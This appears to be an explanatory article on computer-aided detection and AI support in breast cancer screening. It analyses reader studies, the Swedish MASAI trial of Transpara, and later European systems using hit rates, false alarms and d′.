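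A third analysis, which NEJM Clinician summarises, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006. At facilities that adopted prompts, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and the hit rate did not change.

### Why the prompts did not help

Most of the marks were on healthy tissue. In 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested a detection program on 120 old sets of mammograms that readers had originally cleared. Of the 120 women, 31 later had an interval cancer. The program placed an average of 2.8 marks on each set, and it marked something in 82% of the women without cancer. Even if it had marked something in every woman with cancer, the presence of a mark would have raised the odds of cancer by a factor of only 1.2. A mark could still direct the reader to a particular spot, but the program marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the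 31 cases.

Nineteen radiologists read these cases with and without the marks. With the marks, their hit rate rose from 32% to 42% and their false-alarm rate from 17% to 24%. Their d′ was 0.50 without the marks and 0.51 with them, while c fell from 0.71 to 0.45. Every one of the 19 recalled more women. (The low d′ reflects the choice of cases, all of which had already got past a reader.)

Prompts also affected how radiologists judged areas without marks. In a reader study that Patient Care reported, radiologists found 37.4% of unmarked cancers without the program's help and 30.1% with it. They found 82.7% of marked cancers without help and 83.1% with it. An ideal reader would also be stricter where there is no mark, so finding fewer unmarked cancers is not necessarily a mistake, but here the readers gained too little in return. The marks probably added little because radiologists often miss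 a cancer by misjudging a spot they have already seen, and marking the spot does not correct that judgement.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 20 readers judged 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, with the output of a CAD program. The researchers chose the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the program. The readers with the program had a lower hit rate, and the difference was largest for cancers that the program had failed to mark. In a clinic the program would be wrong less often, so the overall loss would be smaller. The two groups were different people, but chance differences in skill would not easily explain why the loss was concentrated on the unmarked cancers.

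An average can hide such effects. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without prompts. They found that the prompts helped some readers and hindered others. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a skilled person who gives a weak detector too much weight does worse than they would alone.

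### Showing the prompt before or after the first reading

If prompts distract readers, it might help to hide them until the reader has formed an opinion. Kunar tested this in two experiments, each with 20 people who had no training in mammography. In each condition they judged 1,000 images, and Kunar had inserted a cancer into 100 of them. Of these 100 images, 60 had a prompt on the cancer, 20 had a prompt in the wrong place, and 20 had no prompt. A quarter of the 900 healthy images had a false prompt.

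In the first experiment, participants either saw the prompts with the image or answered first and could then ask to see them. When the prompts were optional, participants asked for them in only 34% of cases. They missed more cancers with optional prompts than with automatic ones (32% versus 26%) but gave fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%).

In the second experiment, the prompts always appeared after participants gave their first answer, which they could then change. Participants missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared with the image, and the false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. Kunar therefore recommends that all clinics show the prompts after the first answer.

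The evidence for the recommendation is weaker than the totals suggest. The improvement came from images with the prompt in the wrong place. Participants only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where, so someone who believed a false prompt still got credit for a hit. They took about half a second to give their second answer, which left little time to search again. When the prompt was correct, showing it later raised the share of cancers missed from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people were reluctant to change their first answer. Overall d′ was about the same in both conditions.

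US rules already required radiologists to read each mammogram unaided before looking at the prompts. Reading in that order was evidently not enough to make the early programs useful.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, took place in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, with two readers and no AI, or to screening with an AI program called Transpara. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

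Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program could also mark suspicious spots, but readers were supposed to turn the marks on only after looking at the images without them. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and readers were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

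Lång and colleagues published interim results that include the number of cancers found at each risk level. At that point, the AI group had 39,996 women, 306 of whom had no score.

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, no flag | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 30 |
| 10, flagged | 490 | Two | 136 | 278 |

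The program never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, so this was a milder version of the two-threshold systems described earlier. Letting the program clear the women with scores of 1 to 7 would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed at least six of the 244 cancers. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, finding each cancer in this group took about 100 hours of reading, compared with about four hours at scores of 8 and 9. Whether finding one cancer justifies 100 hours of a radiologist's time depends partly on what else the radiologist could do in those hours.

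The design also deliberately used the contingent criterion. Lång and colleagues expected readers who knew the score to be stricter with low-risk examinations and more lenient with high-risk ones. Judging by the cancers found, the odds of cancer were about 80 times as high at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 9. A reader whose evidence was independent of the score should then have recalled women with a score of 10 on evidence one-eightieth as strong as for women with lower scores. The correct shift was certainly smaller, because the program and the reader used the same image.

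Readers recalled more of the high-risk women. Among women in whom they found no cancer, they recalled 7.8% of those with a score of 10 and 1.1% of those with lower scores. We can't tell how much of this difference came from a change in threshold, since images with high scores also look more suspicious and had two readers.

The readers recalled only 39% of the flagged women, despite the instruction. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10 and nobody else, they would have made 2,875 recalls instead of 861 and missed 36 of the 244 cancers. Readers also had some evidence that the program lacked. Of their 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

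### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. The interval cancer counts and d′ values below follow from the published rates.

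| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d′ | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This pattern differs from the one in the early US facilities. Readers found 76 more cancers with only seven more false recalls, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the gain, whatever the shape of the evidence curves.

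The result is less certain for the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They ruled that out, but they did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per thousand women, or about one woman in 4,800.

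The standard group's measured hit rate of 73.8% is probably too high. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. More probably, some women in the standard group had cancers that the readers missed and that had not yet caused symptoms. This is again the problem of partial verification, because doctors don't look for cancer in women who have been cleared and feel well. If the standard group had as many cancers as the AI group, its hit rate was about 63%.

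That would make the program look better at finding cancers, but it wouldn't show how many of the additional cancers mattered. Readers with AI found 76 more at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the others would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to progress. But 33 of those 53 invasive cancers were also of the lowest grade. The next screening round should show whether earlier detection led to fewer advanced cancers.

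Readers with AI detected fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, than readers in the standard group (31 compared with 40). This difference could easily be chance. It could also have occurred because the program gave these cancers low scores and readers then looked less carefully, although Hernström and colleagues cite a study that does not support this explanation.

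The advantage of AI seemed to grow during the trial. At the interim analysis, screening with AI had found 20% more cancers than screening without it. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives about 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 women, a difference of 57%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the program and to trust it. The change between the two periods could be due to chance, so a hospital may not see its own results improve in the same way.

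### Other recent systems

Large studies without random assignment have also found gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from 2026, cites one in which the detection rate rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32%, and the reading workload fell by 34%. In another, the detection rate rose by 18% and the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis rose by 20%. Changes in the women screened or in the readers could have contributed to these results.

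Programs of this generation are about as good as a single radiologist. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the first reader caught 68.6% of cancers and the program caught 68.3%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Both therefore had a d′ of about 2.5. An ideal pair gains most when its members are evenly matched like this.

A new version of a program may improve radiologists' decisions by less than it improves the program's own accuracy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed or could not yet see, so the improvement was all in cancers that radiologists already find. A hospital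 choosing between programs should compare them on the cancers that its radiologists miss.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 mammograms from England's National Health Service. Counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the program had a hit rate of 54.1% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7% (d′ = 1.68), compared with 43.7% and 4.8% for the first reader (d′ = 1.51). When the researchers then ran the program at 12 sites without letting it influence decisions, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed recalibration. In Sweden, Transpara gave a score of 10 to only 7.2% of examinations, although its makers had calibrated it to give that score to about 10%. As with the sepsis program, a hospital needs to check how its own cases score before adopting a threshold.

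### What could explain the better results?

MASAI used a more accurate program than the ones that produced the early prompts. It also used the program's score to decide how many people read each examination, and showed readers a graded risk as well as marks. Any of these differences could have contributed to the better results.

Greater accuracy must account for some of the difference. When a program marks something in 82% of healthy women, its marks give a reader almost no reason to change their mind, whereas Transpara showed marks only for roughly the riskiest 30% of examinations. But nobody has tested both generations of program with the same readers under the same conditions. The comparison groups also differed. The US readers who used the early prompts already recalled about a tenth of healthy women, while MASAI took place in a programme that used double reading and recalled very few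 women.

Giving most women one reader instead of two explains most of the saved work, but it cannot directly explain the additional cancers found, because on its own it should have reduced that number. The allocation could have helped indirectly, because the high-risk examinations were on a separate list in which about one woman in 14 had cancer, and people miss fewer signals when signals are common. Readers with less work may also have been less tired.

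Showing readers the program's results is the more likely reason that more cancers were detected. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a laboratory study in which AI support raised the hit rate from 83% to 86% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 23% to 21%. That study did not examine how to allocate readers, so the information itself seems to have helped. However, laboratory results for the early prompts were also promising.

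Hernström and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one in Sweden and one in Hungary, in which AI and a single reader also found more cancers than two readers did, by 4–5%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results during their first reading. The AI could only send an examination to the consensus meeting. The much larger gain in MASAI may have come from showing radiologists the results earlier, from the different software, or from having two readers for the examinations most likely to show cancer.

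MASAI compared the whole procedure with standard screening, so its results don't show how much each part contributed. A trial could measure this by comparing four groups within one program: standard double reading, double reading with the AI's results displayed, allocation by a score that readers cannot see, and the full MASAI procedure. If screening finds five cancers per thousand women, each group would need about 330,000 women to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two groups.
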